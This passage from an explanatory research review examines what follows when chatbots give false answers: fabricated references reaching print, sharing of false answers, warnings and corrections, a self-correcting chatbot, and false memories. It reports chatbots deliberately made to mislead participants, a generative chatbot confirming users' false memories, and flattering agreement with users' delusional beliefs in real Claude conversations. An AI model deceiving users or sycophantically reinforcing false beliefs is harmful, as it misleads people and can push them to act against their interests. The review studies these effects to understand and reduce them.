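The lawyer's check before filing matters because a false answer can have effects after the conversation ends. The person who accepts it may repeat it to others, see it corrected, or later remember it as fact. Researchers have mostly studied these outcomes by planting falsehoods, often by instructing a model to mislead people.

Unlike the falsehoods researchers choose for experiments, a fabricated answer such as Linda's is an accident. Users can't see that difference, so the results may apply to fabricated answers, but only roughly. The researchers' falsehoods tend to be persuasive, which could exaggerate the effect. A real fabricated answer responds to something the user wanted to know, which could make it easier to remember. The two kinds of falsehood also overlap, because in recent experiments on political persuasion the more persuasive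 chatbots tended to give more inaccurate information, according to Science Media Centre Spain.

### Invented references that reach print

The best evidence that people pass on fabricated answers comes from scientific papers, where an author who accepts a made-up reference passes it on to readers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers against databases of published work. Some references fail to match for ordinary reasons, such as formatting errors, so the researchers counted only the increase in unmatched references since before chatbots were widely used. They project from data up to August that 2025 papers in four large collections contain an estimated 147,000 or so invented references.

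Many papers had a few invented references among mostly real ones, which suggests that authors accepted some of a chatbot's suggestions without looking them up. Editors and reviewers seldom caught them. Zhao and colleagues checked the journal versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. The method can't show whether AI invented any particular reference, so some may be ordinary mistakes.

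An invented reference in print shows that the authors, editors and reviewers all failed to remove it, but not that any reader believed it, since many readers skip the reference list. No study has yet followed a fabricated answer from the person who accepted it to the next person and measured whether that person believed it too. *Hermit Kingdom Through the Lens of Multiple Perspectives* (2025), a study of false answers about North Korea, warns that users may spread misinformation by sharing such answers, but doesn't measure how often they do.

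*When Generated Information Returns* (2026) tracked false claims as they passed between models rather than people. When generated text was fed back into models, complete false claims appeared in the output more often but were explicitly endorsed less often. Some were repeated in cautious wording or attributed to others. It is unknown how human readers would interpret such wording.

### Willingness to share

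Experiments on sharing usually record what people say they would do. In 2024, Nahar, Seo and colleagues tested a general warning, and participants clicked "share" on 11% to 12% of fabricated answers. If people really shared at that rate, each shared answer would have to reach about nine new people, on average, for the claim to keep spreading, which might happen with a post to a large group but not with a message to one friend.

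*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people said they were less willing to share headlines labelled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false. The paper reports no results on sharing from its own two experiments. Blanchard and colleagues list sharing intentions among their outcomes but report only participants' reasoning and trust in AI.

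### Warning people beforehand and correcting them afterwards

Spearing and colleagues tested whether making people distrust AI would protect them from a particular AI-written falsehood. In two experiments, 603 and 620 Americans read an article, without chatting with an AI. A control group read a harmless text. The others read a misleading case for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. The researchers had ChatGPT write this case, with some editing, and the byline named either ChatGPT or a person called Alex Kennedy.

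After a one-minute word puzzle, participants rated how much they agreed with seven statements, such as "lower taxes for high earners would benefit all of society". They then rated their trust in AI-generated information. In both experiments, the article swayed participants, and the byline made no detectable difference.

In the first experiment, one group started by reading a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems pick up human biases and sometimes produce false claims. This lowered trust in AI by about 0.4 standard deviations (calculated from the published statistics) but hardly changed how much the article swayed people. ChatGPT's usual notice, placed after the article, had no detectable effect on trust or on the article's influence.

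The article in the second experiment relied on invented evidence, such as a nonexistent professor's finding that tax incentives raised innovation and patent filings by 30%. The advance warning was longer and explained that AI can make up statistics, quotes and experts. After the article, some participants also read a 77-word correction, which said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and summarized the main criticisms of the theory.

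Without any warning or correction, the article attributed to ChatGPT raised agreement by about 0.85 standard deviations compared with the control group. The warning reduced this effect by 0.25, which could be chance, and the correction reduced it by 0.36. Together they reduced it by about 0.65. (The first and last of these figures are calculated here from the published statistics.)

Spearing and colleagues conclude that only the combination of a correction and a warning discrediting the source eliminated the article's influence. The 0.2 standard deviations that remained could be chance or a real effect. The combined reduction is about the sum of the two separate ones, so there is little evidence that discrediting the source makes a correction work better. The warning may have a small effect of its own, which a comparison between two groups of about 100 people can easily miss.

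The researchers suggest that participants knew too little economics to work out which arguments were wrong. Every article that followed a warning was misleading, so the experiments can't show whether the warning would make people reject accurate articles.

Other experiments give more support to acting early. The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* describes a meta-analysis of 24 publications with 33,801 participants, in which corrective information worked most consistently when people received it before the misinformation. It slightly or moderately reduced how accurate people thought the false material was. This needn't conflict with the weak effect of Spearing and colleagues' warning. People who already know the facts can compare a false claim with them, whereas Spearing and colleagues told participants only that AI can be wrong.

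Both kinds of correction require someone to know which false claim a person has seen or will see. That is feasible for a published article. But Linda's reply appeared on one participant's screen, so only the system that produced it could send a correction.

### A chatbot that corrects itself

For *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) recruited 120 people to chat for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly social chatbot. After some small talk, Drew made a false statement about health, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. After more small talk, a correction came from Drew, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or from a web page.

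The table shows how far belief in the false statement fell and how participants then rated Drew, all on seven-point scales.

| Source of the correction | Fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The study detected no difference in how much the three corrections reduced belief, but participants found Drew clearly more credible when Drew delivered the correction. The paper reports the average fall in belief but not the final level, so readers can't tell whether the false belief disappeared. No group went without a correction, but a fall of nearly three points is too large to be explained just by people rating the same statement twice. Participants gave both ratings in a single session, so the results don't show whether the belief returned later.

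Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction left Drew's credibility undamaged. Their design can't establish that, because participants rated Drew's credibility only at the end and no group encountered an error-free version of Drew. Drew's own correction may have raised its credibility, or the outside corrections may have lowered it. The groups were also small, and the statistics cover only 102 of the 120 participants.

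A higher rating helps the user only if Drew's other answers are reliable. One participant reported trusting Drew's statements more after learning that it could correct misinformation. But the researchers had scripted both the mistake and the correction. A real chatbot has to find its own errors, and it will miss some. A user who has seen it correct one answer might then assume that the answers it didn't correct are right.

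Friendliness could also count against Drew once people learned of the mistake. One person who heard the correction from Dr. Kerry concluded that Drew had been so friendly in order to hide its lies. When Drew gave the correction itself, people who had told it more about themselves changed their minds more, but this result comes from only about 33 people.

### False memories after a conversation

People can also misremember where a claim came from. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article and then assigned them to five groups. One group did nothing further, one read an honest summary of the article, one read a misleading summary, one discussed the article with an honest chatbot, and one discussed it with a misleading chatbot.

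*Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with 36 people in each group and articles about elections in Thailand, drug development and shoplifting in the UK. GPT-4o wrote the summaries and ran the chats, mixing false points with true ones in the misleading versions. Participants then answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether each of 15 points had appeared in the article, and rated their confidence. Ten of the points came from the article and five were misinformation.

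People who talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and correctly remembered the fewest real points. *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, an anonymous online summary of the paper, reports that they had 2.92 times as many false memories as people who only read the article. This comparison makes the effect look larger, because people who only read the article never encountered the false points and could say "yes" to them only by mistake or by guessing.

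The misleading summary is a better comparison because its readers also saw misinformation. They had slightly more false memories than people in the control and honest groups, but according to Hedrih the difference could be due to chance. Discussing a falsehood therefore seems to produce more false memories than reading one. The reason is unclear, because a conversation may also repeat a false point or hold people's attention for longer.

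The test measured memory of the article, not belief in the chatbot's claim. Someone who wrongly answered "yes" may have remembered the claim and forgotten only that it came from the chatbot. That mistake is still harmful because it gives the chatbot's claim the article's authority. Someone could also believe the claim while knowing that the article never mentioned it.

Participants took this test immediately, but an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers included a follow-up after a week. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a crime and then asked some of them misleading questions through a survey, a scripted chatbot or a generative one. In one case, the robbers had arrived on foot, but the generative chatbot suggested that they came by car. It then confirmed the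 participant's false memory and explained why the detail mattered.

In an MIT Media Lab study, a generative chatbot misled people in 36.4% of their responses. It produced more than three times as many immediate false memories as the control condition and 1.7 times as many as a survey. A week later, the number of false memories was unchanged, and the chatbot users were still more confident in them than people in the control condition were. The researchers had planted the false details in the questions, so the result applies most directly to chatbots that go along with a false premise.

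### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of false belief in 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, the team used AI models to analyze the conversations. One model filtered out conversations with no apparent risk, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated how likely the rest were to distort the user's view of reality. When it rated the risk moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief.

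It found such signs in 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,100. Some users wrote messages such as "you've opened my eyes", and some acted on the belief by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 such cases, though the rate may be quite different for chatbots other than Claude and their users.

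Among conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion, the most common cause was flattering agreement with what the user already believed, for example that government agents were following them. Outright fabrication, as in Linda's case, was rare. The AI reader may have missed some of it, since an invented but plausible fact is hard to recognize from the transcript alone.

Inferring belief from text can undercount or overcount false beliefs. The researchers think 0.048% is probably an underestimate, because users can act on a false belief without mentioning it. A participant who wrote down Linda's answer and closed the window would have left no sign in the chat. Overcounting is also possible, because "this makes so much sense" may be politeness, and a user may have held the belief before the conversation began. The rate is so low that if the AI reader wrongly flagged just one conversation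 in 5,000, false alarms would make up about 40% of the reported cases.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief received positive ratings more often than average. Conversations in which users seemed to have acted against their own values, such as by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it, received positive ratings less often than average. Users who still believe a false claim have no reason to complain about it, unlike users who regret a message they sent.
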